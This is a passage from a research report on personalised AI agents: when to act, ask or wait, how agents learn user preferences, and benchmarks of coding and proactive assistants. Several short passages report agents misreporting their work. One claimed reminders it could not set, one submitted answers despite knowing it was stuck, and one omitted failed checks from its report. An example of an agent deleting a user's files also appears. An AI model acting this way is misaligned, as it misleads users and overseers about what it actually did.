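A likelier reason is that the questions were closer to the evidence the models had. The survey twins saw a person's answers to other questions from the same survey, and the interviews gave a basis for inferring about four in ten answers and contained another one in ten outright, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. If so, a long interview about Dana's life would help an agent predict her opinions but would help little with her invoices, unless the interviewer asked about them.

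The economic games support that reading. Personal data didn't help predict how people would divide money, even with Opus. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys about people's lives and opinions, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 for guessing the average choice. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so there was room for better predictions. The lack of improvement matters here because much of Dana's work for clients involves money.

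For 200 participants, the researchers also had Opus state a probability for each possible survey answer. The probabilities were well calibrated whether the model had only demographics or the interview and surveys too. The researchers measured how informative they were with a skill score, the share by which a forecast improves on the Brier score of a baseline. The score was 0.03 with demographics alone and 0.28 with the full data, using the overall distribution of answers as the baseline. The general user model scored about 0.06 in the email study and −0.69 in the screen trial, using a constant forecast as the baseline. The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the survey results show that good confidence scores about individuals are possible.

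*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results. In this study, language models read people's Facebook posts and filled in a personality questionnaire as those people. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more text did not reliably reduce the error. They were most accurate for people near the middle of each trait. They often placed everyone close to the middle, which keeps the average error low because most people are there. The models included GPT-4, which is now old, and Facebook posts provide less evidence about a person than a two-hour interview. Still, any model is worth checking for this tendency to stay near the average. Dana's agent should separately report its accuracy on cases where she departs from the average, such as the 12 invoices she held.

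### What she will do and what she wants done

An agent needs more than these tests measure. A model could predict Dana's bad habits perfectly and still give the agent no indication of whether she wants help with them. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of an assistant that cancels a student's meetings with an adviser to make time for ice cream.

The opposite mistake is to take over something the person would rather do themselves. In the five-day trial, one participant was planning a honeymoon. A model of that person's next actions would correctly predict hours of travel research, and an agent could have done it all. The assistant instead offered a few ideas for the schedule, because the user model recorded that the participant enjoyed planning trips. The participant was glad that it hadn't tried to redo the whole thing.

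Testing for this requires a different record from the one Dana's computer keeps. Benchmarks of coding agents and of computer use mostly test whether an agent can finish a task, not whether a particular user wanted it done. A developer could take 60 past situations, have the agent propose an action for each, and ask Dana whether she would have wanted it, wanted it changed, or preferred to handle the matter herself. As a baseline, the developer would mix in unlabeled proposals from an agent that has no information about her. Her accountant would have to judge the proposals she can't, as with the tax line.

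## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

The model of Dana gives a 70% chance that she will hold Miller's invoice while his complaint is open. If that forecast also reflects what she wants, there is a 30% chance that she would like the invoice to go out today. The agent can send it, ask her or do nothing. The best choice depends on that probability, what she gains if the agent guesses right and what she loses if it guesses wrong.

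### A threshold for acting

The usual rule for this choice goes back to Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which describes LookOut, a scheduling program for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut used its text to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it opened the calendar with a draft appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

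Leaving aside the option to ask, there are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the help or doesn't, and the program either gives it or doesn't. Horvitz assigns a value to each. The program should act when acting has a higher expected value than not acting, given the probability that the user wants the help.

Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on their general user model and tested in the five-day trial, uses a version of this rule to decide whether to show a suggestion. It needs four numbers:

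- P is the probability that the user will find the suggestion valuable.
- B is the benefit if the user wants the help and gets it.
- C_FP is the cost of a false positive, which is help the user didn't want.
- C_FN is the cost of a false negative, which is a failure to give help the user did want.

The two options then have these average values:

value of interrupting = P × B − (1 − P) × C_FP

value of staying silent = −P × C_FN

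Interrupting is better when the first value is larger than the second. Moving every term that contains P to one side gives P × (B + C_FN + C_FP) > C_FP, so Gumbo should interrupt when:

P > C_FP / (B + C_FN + C_FP)

A language model uses the user model's information about the person to estimate P and to rate the benefit of help, the cost of unwanted help and the cost of missing help from 1 to 10. If these ratings are 6, 4 and 2, the threshold is 4/12, or about 0.33, and Gumbo shows the suggestion when P is above it.

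These ratings can count the same benefit twice. The prompt has separate ratings for how helpful the assistance would be (B) and how badly the user would fare without it (C_FN), which often describe the same thing. If an agent saves Dana ten minutes by sending an invoice she wants sent, she loses the same ten minutes when it doesn't. Suppose she loses 60 minutes if the agent sends one she doesn't want sent. The correct threshold is 60/(10 + 60), or 0.86, but entering the ten minutes as both B and C_FN lowers it to 60/(10 + 10 + 60), or 0.75. At P = 0.8 the agent would then act, and she would lose four minutes on average. Developers can avoid this by measuring every outcome against what happens if the agent does nothing, which makes C_FN zero.

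Another problem is that ratings run only from 1 to 10, so the threshold can never exceed 10/12, or 0.83, however disastrous a mistake would be. This is acceptable for Gumbo because its designers let it do only work without irreversible side effects. For example, it may look for a shop that rents suits, but not order a suit. An agent that sends invoices needs to measure losses in real units, such as minutes or money.

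### Adding the option of asking

Suppose again that a correctly sent invoice saves Dana ten minutes and a wrongly sent one costs her 60, mostly in apologies to Miller. A question takes her one minute. If she answers it correctly and the agent does as she says, the three options have these values:

| Option | Average value in minutes | Value at P = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Send the invoice | 10P − 60(1 − P) | −39 |
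| Ask first | 10P − 1 | 2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than waiting when 10P is more than 1, which means P is above 0.10. Sending is better than asking when 60(1 − P) is less than 1, which means P is above 0.983. The agent should ask when P is between those two values, as it is when there is a 30% chance that Dana wants the invoice sent.

The result is different for the half-finished fix to her export script, because her code history keeps the old version and she could reverse an unwanted change in perhaps three minutes. If the benefit and the time a question takes stay the same, the agent should make the change without asking whenever 3(1 − P) is less than 1, which means when P is above 0.67.

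In general, the agent should act without asking when P is above:

1 − (cost of a question / cost of an error)

The formula leaves out the action's benefit because Dana gets it whether the agent acts without asking or asks first and she says yes. So an action's usefulness is no reason to skip the question. The harm from an error matters instead, and it depends largely on whether she can undo the error.

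Making an action reversible can therefore help more than improving the forecast. If the agent holds the invoice in an outbox for an hour and tells Dana, she might need only three minutes to cancel it, provided she notices the mistake in time. If she misses one wrong invoice in ten, an error takes an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 60, or 8.7 minutes of her time, and the threshold for acting rises from 0.67 to 0.89.

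The agent can also do part of the job. When a program is unsure, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user pick. Dana's agent could prepare Miller's invoice and leave it unsent, which would save most of the ten minutes and risk almost nothing. In *When Should an AI Act?*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) also argue for varying the strength of an intervention instead of switching it on or off, though they haven't tested their principles.

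### Where the numbers come from

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of P, because a threshold of 0.983 allows only one error in 60. Even if the model had correctly predicted all 60 invoices in Dana's held-out test, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. Ruling out an error rate above one in 60 with 95% confidence would take about 180 correct forecasts in a row, or a year and a half of invoices at ten a month. The general user model's confidence scores are also too coarse, because they come in steps of 0.1 and only the top score would pass. When a mistake would be as serious as a wrong invoice, the agent will rarely have enough evidence to act without asking.

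The time a question takes from Dana also varies. One minute is a fair estimate if she is already reading her mail. If the question interrupts a call with a client, it might take 15 minutes, more than the invoice would save, and the agent should keep it for later. Horvitz measured how long people spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They spent longer on long messages, up to a point, so LookOut adjusted the delay before its offers accordingly.

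Questions that each disrupt the user only slightly can also add up to a major interruption. Horvitz's rule treats each decision separately, and Shaikh and colleagues found that too many suggestions still passed the threshold, so they limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute.

### How Gumbo's suggestions turned out

Participants in the five-day trial rated 25% of Gumbo's suggestions as strong or excellent (6 or 7 on a seven-point scale). One person had moved to Gmail and never worked out how to turn on notifications, so Gumbo produced a step-by-step guide. It also inferred the same person's favourite game character from the parts of video streams they paused and replayed, and suggested other streamers who played that character.

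Participants also said that 20.69% of suggestions were on track but that Gumbo failed to carry them out. In one case it reported that it had scheduled reminders, although it had no access to the computer's notifications. Gumbo's rule doesn't account for such failures, because P measures only whether the user would value the help.

Asking permission doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying out the task. Suppose Dana approves an invoice, but the agent gets one in five approved invoices wrong. If a correct invoice saves her 10 minutes and a wrong one loses her 60, the average value of going ahead is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60, or −4 minutes, before counting the time she spends answering the question. To catch the mistakes, she would also have to check the finished invoice.

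Gumbo's suggestions also sometimes came too late, when the person was just finishing the task or had already completed it. Gumbo prompts the language model to estimate how quickly a suggestion's benefit will fade, but the published formula does not use that estimate.

The trial didn't test Gumbo without the rule, so it can't show how much the threshold improved the suggestions. One participant suggested that the system ask when it was unsure about them, which the rule doesn't allow for, and thought they would have been happier with a suggestion based on their answer.

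### Learning when to offer help

Coco, the desktop assistant described in *Deep Personalization* (November 2026), learns its timing from the user's behaviour instead of calculating it from rated costs. Its observing component decides at each step whether to offer help. It then collects three kinds of evidence:

- **Acceptance.** If the user engages with an offer, Coco treats the decision to help as correct.
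- **Dismissal.** If the user rejects the offer, Coco treats the decision as a mistake.
- **Missed chances.** When Coco has stayed silent, it later looks for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating the same operation, getting stuck or turning to an AI tool.

Coco needs to learn from missed chances as well as from reactions to its offers, because otherwise it could avoid every rejection by staying silent. Missed chances are weaker evidence, though. Dana may repeat an operation to check her own work, for example.

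For each mistake, a language model writes the decision Coco should have made. Coco uses these corrections either to train an adapter or to revise a list of instructions in its prompt. When one of the researchers used it for a week, it learned by the second day that a visible "TODO" was often a chance to help. By the fifth day, it had learned to help when the researcher was filling in a TODO but not when they were scrolling through the document. By the seventh, it had learned that they welcomed help with writing missing text but not with inserting material they had already verified.

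The researchers measured Coco's timing with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of Coco's offers that the user wanted. Recall is how often Coco offered help when the user wanted it.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Dana needs help on eight occasions, and Coco offers it ten times but only four of those offers are wanted. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.44. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so an assistant can't score well by interrupting constantly or by hardly ever speaking up. But F1 treats an unwanted offer and a missed chance as equally bad, whereas the expected-value rule gives each its own penalty.

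For their benchmark, OSWorld-Persona, the researchers took recordings of 108 computer sessions and had a language model play four users with different attitudes to help. Before adaptation, the average F1 score ranged from 0.12 to 0.19 across three models small enough to run locally. With the better method for each model, it rose to between 0.35 and 0.48. The details for the most successful model, Qwen-3.5-9B, are less even:

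| Simulated user | F1 before adaptation | F1 after adaptation | F1 when given a description of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation first | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Eager, hands-on | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Learning-oriented | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Reserved | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first two users. Adaptation made no difference for the learning-oriented user, who wants help only when stuck. The average share of moments when Coco offered unneeded help also rose, from 5% to 25%. The researchers call such increases slight, but they would probably matter to someone who mostly wants to be left alone.

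Ten people also used Coco for a week on their own computers. A thumbs-up counted as a correct offer, a thumbs-down or unopened suggestion as an unwanted one, and a direct request for help while Coco was silent as a missed chance. The average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten received no suggestion they found helpful on the first day, but all six received one later.

This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group using a version that didn't adapt. The score could also rise without better timing if users asked for help less often. Suppose Coco makes four helpful and four unwanted offers, and the user asks for help six times while it is silent, giving an F1 of 0.44. If the user gives up on Coco and asks only twice, F1 rises to 0.57 with the same offers. The researchers acknowledge that they may have undercounted missed chances, because people don't always ask for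 the help they want.

### Seeing needs that aren't there

*PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can anticipate what a person wants by looking at screenshots. It contains 100 recordings of phone and computer use, averaging about 32 screenshots, each paired with three user profiles. A chat about dinner, for example, might call for a restaurant booking and a calendar entry. The recordings also include aimless browsing, and when a recording contains nothing else, the right response is to suggest nothing.

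The final score multiplies the F1 score on recordings that contain real needs by a factor for restraint:

restraint = 1 / (1 + ln(1 + n))

Here n is the average number of suggestions the model makes for recordings that call for none. The best model, Seed-1.8, had a final score of 28.05 out of 100, against 90.35 for people. Its restraint factor of 0.50 implies about 1.7 needless suggestions per such recording. GPT-5.2, without the memory system the researchers built for the test, made about eight.

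The models missed few real needs. With the memory system, GPT-5.2 found 85% of them, close to the 90% that people found. But only 51% of its suggestions were right, compared with 92% when the researchers removed the irrelevant screenshots. Most of what an assistant sees when it watches Dana all day will be irrelevant.

The test probably exaggerates the gap between models and people somewhat. Its correct answers were the needs that at least two of three human annotators had identified, rather than what the people in the recordings wanted, and human testers tend to agree with human annotators. The test also measures needs that most observers would recognise, so a model could lose marks for correctly predicting an unusual habit of Dana's. The models tested were from early 2026, and newer ones may show more restraint.

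### Noticing that information is missing

An agent that already has a task may still lack information that only the user can supply. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary details in each. One task asks for the number of "quick" pit stops in a motor race without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about the missing details.

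In April 2026 the best models solved far fewer tasks when the instructions were incomplete. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.3% of the database tasks and 9.4% of the programming tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.7% and 69.1% with complete instructions. OpenAI's models rarely asked for the missing details. Claude detected that something was missing more often, but in 45% of the failures the researchers classed as alignment failures, it submitted an answer even though its reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck.

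Agents couldn't have solved this by asking everything at the start. When the researchers let Claude explore the database, it asked about 61% of the details missing from a task, compared with 11% when it could only read the task. Dana's agent likewise has to open her project folder to discover that there are two copies of the export script.

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with a version of F1. Precision is the share of questions that concern a missing detail, and recall is the share of missing details the agent asks about. An agent that finds four of five missing details by asking 50 questions has a precision of 8% and scores 14.5%.

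They also trained a smaller model to ask better questions by giving it 0.3 points for each relevant question and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. By the reasoning behind Gumbo's rule, a question is worth asking under these rewards if its chance of being relevant is more than 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1), or 25%. The model was also rewarded for the share of missing details it found, which further increased the incentive to ask. It got better at both asking questions and solving tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks.

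Larger models have since made rapid progress. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. These figures appear to be the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.33 in this ranking but had about 24 across both kinds of task in April, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. Within the December ranking, Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Opus 4.6.

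The best agents must now be asking for most of the missing information, since the tasks are nearly impossible without it. The ranking doesn't show how many needless questions they also ask. An agent that gets three attempts at a programming task would get only one at sending Miller's invoice. The instructions also tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't find something out. Because the designers made the missing details impossible to infer, the test can't show whether an agent recognizes when a user model makes a question unnecessary.

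### What developers tell their models

Developers also give their models written guidance on unstated wishes. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, separates two risks when a model acts for someone: it may pursue the wrong goal, or it may understand the task and carry it out badly (OpenAI, 2025). An agent that deletes every file on a user's desktop when asked to "clean up my desktop" has pursued the wrong goal. OpenAI wants its models to consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

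The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes a similar approach. Anthropic wants Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to consider the goals and unstated standards behind them. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants. During long tasks, Anthropic encourages Claude to avoid long waits by making its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic considers pausing for confirmation most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

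Both developers' advice fits the calculation for Dana, in which the agent fixes the script and asks about the invoice. Neither developer gives a figure for how sure a model must be. No single figure would suit every user, because the consequences of a mistake vary, and the hour Dana would spend apologizing to Miller is specific to her business. LookOut let users enter their own values for each outcome or set the two thresholds directly, and Dana's agent could offer her the same settings.

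## Writing code the way a developer would want it

By the threshold worked out above, Dana's agent can repair the export script without asking once it is about 67% sure she wants the repair. But several quite different repairs would restore Miller's column, and Dana would be happy with only some of them. The agent therefore has to predict her choices on points her request doesn't mention.

| Choice | For the export script | Who else has to live with it |
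|---|---|---|
| Libraries | Use what the script already has, or install something new | Anyone who runs the script, including Miller |
| Tests | One test for the lost column, a full set, or none | Anyone who maintains the code later |
| Size of the edit | Change one line, or clean up the file as well | Anyone who reviews the change |
| Documentation | A comment, an entry in the list of changes, or neither | Anyone who maintains the code later |
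| Questions | Ask at the start, ask along the way, or don't ask | Nobody |

A developer may not want the agent to edit any code. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) classified the messages from 4,782 sessions in which software engineers worked with a coding agent. Only about 45% of the messages were about bug fixes or new features, compared with 94% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of coding agents. In the others, the engineers asked for things like explanations, plans and reviews.

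Coding agents often guess wrong about what a developer wants. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Only 59% of the agents' code ended up in the developers' saved versions. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work on half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout but corrects the details. These figures include complaints about broken code, so they don't show how often developers disliked code that worked.

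### Personal preference and project convention

Suppose Dana also contributes fixes to an open-source invoicing library whose maintainers require a written description of every function. Her personal preference is to leave these out, as she always does in her own scripts, but including them is a convention of the project.

The makers of coding agents disagree about whether a developer's personal instructions should take precedence over a project's. GitHub ranks a user's personal instructions to its Copilot assistant above the repository's and puts the organisation's last, though the model receives all of them. For the command-line version of Copilot, GitHub defines no general order between personal and repository files and advises users to avoid conflicts. In Anthropic's Claude Code, instructions from a more specific location override those from a broader one, so a project's file takes precedence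 over a developer's file of preferences for all projects.

A better rule would depend on who the choice affects. The agent should follow the project's conventions in shared code, because other people will read and maintain it after Dana has moved on. It should follow her preferences about how many questions to ask her and how much to explain, because these affect only her. It can also follow her preferences where the project has no convention. If she explicitly tells the agent to break a convention, it can do so, but it should warn her that the maintainers may reject the change.

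When a developer, Dana, works in her own codebase, she is the only maintainer, so her preferences and the project's rules usually don't conflict. An agent that learns from her history can still confuse them. If most of her recent work was for a shared library that requires a description of every function, the agent may conclude that Dana likes writing these descriptions and start adding them to her private scripts. To avoid this, it should record which project each observation came from, and treat a habit as personal only if she keeps it up where no rule requires it.

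Writing conventions down helps a coding agent follow them, but may not make it better at programming. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested the instruction files that developers add to their projects for coding agents. Agents followed the instructions well and did more testing and exploring, but their performance didn't improve significantly.

### One bug fix and three misreadings

Dana now asks her agent to "fix the missing column in Miller's export". The script removes every empty column, and Miller's discount column was empty because he gave no discounts last month.

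Of Dana's last 40 bug fixes, 34 changed fewer than ten lines of code and 31 came with a new test. The agent infers that she wants a minimal edit and a test. It deletes the line that removes blank columns, then writes a test that exports a table with a blank discount column and checks that the column is still there. Dana can review this in a minute. If the agent had misread her, it would have made a different change or left out the test.

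| What the agent inferred | What Dana finds in the change | Do the tests pass? |
|---|---|---|
| She wants a small edit and a test | One line removed and eight lines of test added | Yes |
| She would like the code tidied too | 240 changed lines in six files, with the repair among them | Yes |
| She wants only Miller's copy of the script repaired | The same nine lines as in the top row, but her experimental copy still has the fault | Yes |
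| She wants blank values filled in | The column is back with a zero in every row, and the new test expects zeros | Yes |

The tests pass every time because they compare the code's output with an expected result. The one-line repair and the 240-line repair both work and produce the same output, so testing the output can't show which size of edit a developer would prefer. The zeros do change the output, but the agent based the new test on the same misunderstanding as the code. A test Dana had written earlier might have caught them.

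A developer can easily see when an agent has edited too much, but she may not notice if it fixes a fault and leaves the same fault in her experimental copy, because the change doesn't include that file. The agent should therefore report, along with the change, its assumption that she wanted the copy left alone, for example: "I left your experimental copy alone, but it has the same fault."

### A second agent that models the developer

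Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, give the job of predicting the developer to a separate agent. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else wants or believes. One agent writes the code, and the other maintains a model of the developer in three tiers of memory:

- **Raw sessions.** The complete record of earlier work with the coding agent.
- **Session summaries.** What the developer was trying to do in each session, how they communicated and which preferences they revealed.
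- **An overall profile.** The patterns that recur across sessions, such as "write tests first" or "prefers short answers".

When Dana asks for her repair, the coding agent can send the modelling agent a question along with the session so far. The modelling agent always sees the overall profile, and it can search or read the older records, by default up to three times, before it returns its advice and a confidence score. It might advise the coding agent to keep the edit small, add a test and ask Dana any questions at the start. After the session, the modelling agent writes a new summary and updates the profile.

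The researchers gave the two jobs to separate agents so that a long personal history wouldn't distract the coding agent. In a preliminary trial on 100 tasks, a single agent that did both jobs solved only 27%. Letting the coding agent search the raw history itself also helped less than using a separate agent, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the share of solved tasks from 18.7% to 14.4%.

The main test used 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, rewritten to be vague. GPT-5 simulated the developers, using 15 profiles drawn from 453 real sessions, and the agents could consult earlier sessions with the same developer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, the pair of agents solved 59.7% of tasks, while the coding agent alone solved 18.1%.

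This difference is large, but it is probably weak evidence about coding preferences. A task counted as solved if the code passed the original projects' tests, which don't check whether the agent named a branch the way the developer likes. The earlier sessions came from unrelated work, so they were unlikely to contain the missing details. The simulated developer had those details because the researchers had given it the full issue and hints about the solution. Under some profiles, it answered only the first of several questions, or refused to answer any once work had started. An agent that knew this could ask its most important question first and get the answer.

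The pair's advantage on an older benchmark, where the simulated users had no individual profiles, fits this explanation. The pair solved 63.4%, compared with 51.9% for the coding agent alone. Predicting how someone will respond to questions is useful in itself, but if Dana doesn't know why the column disappeared, even a perfectly timed question won't produce the solution.

The simulated developers also rated the agents, and the pair scored 3.62 out of 5 against 2.57. In 21.5% of cases, they gave the pair a high rating for a task it had failed to solve. The researchers checked 44 of these cases and concluded that the simulated developers were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication. They treat a higher rate of such cases as better. A higher rate could be a risk for Dana, because a pleasant manner might make her less likely to notice that Miller's column is still missing.

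### Three weeks with 17 developers

Zhou, Chen and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system for their own work for three weeks. Over 209 sessions, the modelling agent made 174 suggestions about what the developer wanted. Developers accepted 74.1% unchanged and another 12.1% after changing them. Accepted suggestions typically had confidence scores of 90–95%, while rejected ones often had lower scores, such as 70%.

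The study had no control group, and the researchers didn't collect the code because they wanted to protect privacy. It therefore can't show whether the suggestions led to better software or saved time. It also can't show how much the suggestions were tailored to each developer, because it didn't compare them with suggestions based on somebody else's profile. The researchers single out two suggestions as useful, to add tests for a new function and to keep the edit minimal, but many developers would accept both from an agent that had no information about them.

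### Your own skill file or a stranger's

Huang, Du and Lan (2026) made that comparison in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* with skill files, which are written instructions that an agent loads before it starts work. They took 206 sessions by 13 developers from the collection Baumann and colleagues published, and used 80% of each developer's sessions for learning and the rest for testing.

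A program first searched the developer's messages for signs of how they liked to work and drafted a skill file. A language model then revised the draft, keeping only rules that the developer's messages supported in at least two sessions. The instructions for this step sensibly protect people like Dana by allowing "minimal" to mean leaving out unrelated changes, but never doing less than the developer asked.

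The researchers replayed each test session from its original starting point, with a language model playing the developer and asking for anything the agent had missed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored each result from 0 to 100. They repeated this with five random splits of the sessions, which gave 210 replays for each condition. In the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the skill files and the code.

| Skill file | Average score | Replays in which the simulated developer asked for more |
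|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 24.8% |
| The developer's own | 67.6 | 31.0% |
| Another developer's | 67.8 | 27.6% |
| One file drawn from all 13 developers | 68.4 | 30.0% |

A stranger's file worked as well as the developer's own. Only the shared file was significantly better than no file, although its lead over the developers' own files was too small to be reliable. Leaving a developer's own sessions out of the shared file barely changed that developer's score (68.37 against 68.38), so the shared file's advantage came from general advice.

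The researchers also tested the personal files with eight combinations of models, including GPT-6 Astra. The files raised the average score in six, but only one improvement was statistically significant. If the files had no effect and the eight tests were independent, there would still be about a one in five chance of at least one result that strong.

The files did change how the agents worked. With a personal file, the share of runs in which the agent reported a successful check of the code rose from 43% to 59%. With another developer's file it rose to 54%, so most of this effect came from having any file. Agents with personal files also edited more files on average (2.22 against 1.65) and used about a third more text, which a developer who wants small edits might not like.

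The profiles were mostly accurate. Two doctoral students compared 91 claims from the profiles with the developers' messages, and each found at least weak support for about 87% of the claims. Evidently, an agent can have an accurate profile of a developer without doing better work for them.

One encouraging result came from 12 test tasks for which the developer had at least six related sessions in the learning set. On these tasks, scores were about ten points higher with the developer's personal file than with no file, and about nine points higher than with a stranger's file. All 12 tasks come from a single split of the data, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, personal files would suit someone like Dana, who repeatedly repairs the same few scripts.

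The experiment was also poorly suited to measuring how well the work fit the developer's preferences. The simulated developer and the judge worked from a summary of each task, and the researchers had told the model that wrote the summaries to leave out personal style preferences. If Dana always wants descriptive names for her branches, an agent that remembered this would have earned little or no credit for it. The study therefore gives some evidence that personal information does little to improve the work, but much less evidence about whether it makes the work suit the developer better.

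### Code that works and code that suits the user

*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has 100 programming tasks, each paired with a fictional user who has one to three extra requirements. For example, a student wants an explanation, and a shop owner can't install software. The benchmark checks separately whether the agent solved the original task and whether it met the user's requirements. An agent passes only if it does both.

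In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting had the best result, 48%. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 42%, Claude Opus 5.5 40% and Claude Fable 5.1 39%.

In one failure, the agent fixed a bug for a first-time contributor to a project. The original tests passed and the agent gave the explanation the user required, but its list of changes didn't properly separate its own work from a file the user had already changed. It also left its earlier failed checks out of the final report. Maintainers would have a hard time reviewing such a contribution, even though the code works.

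GPT-6 Luna more often met the user's personal requirements without delivering working software than delivered working software that missed those requirements. It met the requirements in 50% of the 100 tasks and solved the original task in 24%, but did both in only 19%. It therefore met only the personal requirements in roughly 31 tasks and solved only the original task in about five. Wang and colleagues give this breakdown for no other model.

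GPT-6 Luna solved 45% of the tasks when the researchers removed the fictional users and their requirements, which suggests that attending to a user's demands can interfere with programming. But part of the gap between its scores with and without users comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They had used the same model to screen them, looking for tasks it could solve in their original form but failed once they added a user.

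None of this required predicting anything from the user's history, because the simulated users stated their requirements during the session. Revealing all of them in the opening message raised GPT-6 Luna's pass rate only from 19% to 20%. For this model at least, the main difficulty was doing what the user had asked, and predicting the request better would have helped very little.

### From knowing a preference to following it

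*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty with preferences that an agent already has on record. The study took 19 tasks from two months of one developer's sessions, with 29 preferences to check, such as cleaning up temporary files before finishing. It removed the preferences from the requests and tested six models. Agents satisfied 31.6% of the preferences with no information about the developer, 42.5% with the memory service Mem0, and 55% when given all the developer's rules. They sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it.

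Rules that came with a check on the agent's work reached 70.1%. TellOnce, the system built on this result, turns a user's correction into a rule that specifies where it applies and any exceptions. Where possible, it also prepares a check, either a small program or a question for a language model. If the agent's work fails the check, the system can block the action or send the work back for revision. The user's current instructions override anything the system has learned.

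On ClawArena, a general benchmark for agents, GPT-5.6 Luna broke a simulated user's preferences in 34.7% of rounds with TellOnce and 73.6% with the best competing memory system. Its task scores were nearly the same, at 77.2 and 77.0. Results for two other models and for a set of travel-planning tasks followed the same general pattern.

In a separate test on programming tasks, the system learned from feedback about the work itself, such as problems in an earlier solution. With that feedback, GPT-5.6 Sol's final score rose from 62.8 to 68.2, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose only from 57.6 to 58.2. The feedback was about what makes a solution good, so it would probably have helped with another developer's tasks too.

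Preferences about the conversation may be harder to learn than preferences about code. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether four memory systems could learn how each of four users wanted an agent to help. Systems that search stored memories did no better than an agent without any memory. A memory kept in files did better, but the agent also applied preferences where they didn't belong. Even with the right preference available, an agent often fell back on its default way of interacting. So if Dana wants the agent to ask all its questions at the start of client work and none during her experiments, it may well mix the two up.

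An automatic check can't correct a misread preference, because it enforces whatever rule the system has learned. Suppose a developer once told the agent to "keep it small" because someone was waiting, and the system turned this into a rule for all her code. The check would then reject the repair she wants, which also fixes the experimental copy of her code. If she can see the rule, she can correct it, for example to "fix the same fault wherever it occurs, and change nothing else".

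## Replying to messages in a person's name

After the export script is repaired, Miller writes to Dana again. His column is back, but he lost two days over it, and he asks what she is going to do about this month's bill. Her agent drafts a reply: "Sorry about the two days. I'll take 10% off this month." The draft has two lines and no greeting, which is how Dana writes to Miller. But Dana would not offer the discount, because she would rather lose Miller than work for less.

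The agent had to make four predictions to write this reply.

| Prediction | Main evidence | What Dana would want here |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to answer | Which emails she answers, and how soon | An answer, because Miller asked a question |
| What to say | Her mail, files and code history | The fault is fixed and she is sorry about the delay |
| What to commit to | Past prices and promises, and her stated rules | Nothing |
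| How to sound | Her earlier emails to Miller | Two lines and no greeting |

The draft's only mistake is the commitment, for which the agent has the least evidence. Every email Dana has sent is an example of her style, but few contain a promise about money, and there is usually no record of the discounts she decided against. Without such evidence, a language model is likely to offer a discount, as many businesses do for an annoyed customer. Dana may also skim a draft that sounds like her own writing and miss the mistake.

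Before the agent shows Dana a draft, it can check the commitments separately by listing every price, date, promise and admission of fault, and looking for a rule or an earlier case that supports each one. It would find nothing to support the discount, so it should remove it and ask her about the bill.

### From short replies to agents that send

Google's Smart Reply, which Kannan and colleagues described in 2016, suggested a few very short replies to an email, and the user could tap one. A tap could commit the user to a meeting, but they could read the whole reply at a glance. Smart Compose, which followed a few years later, suggested ways to finish a sentence as the user typed.

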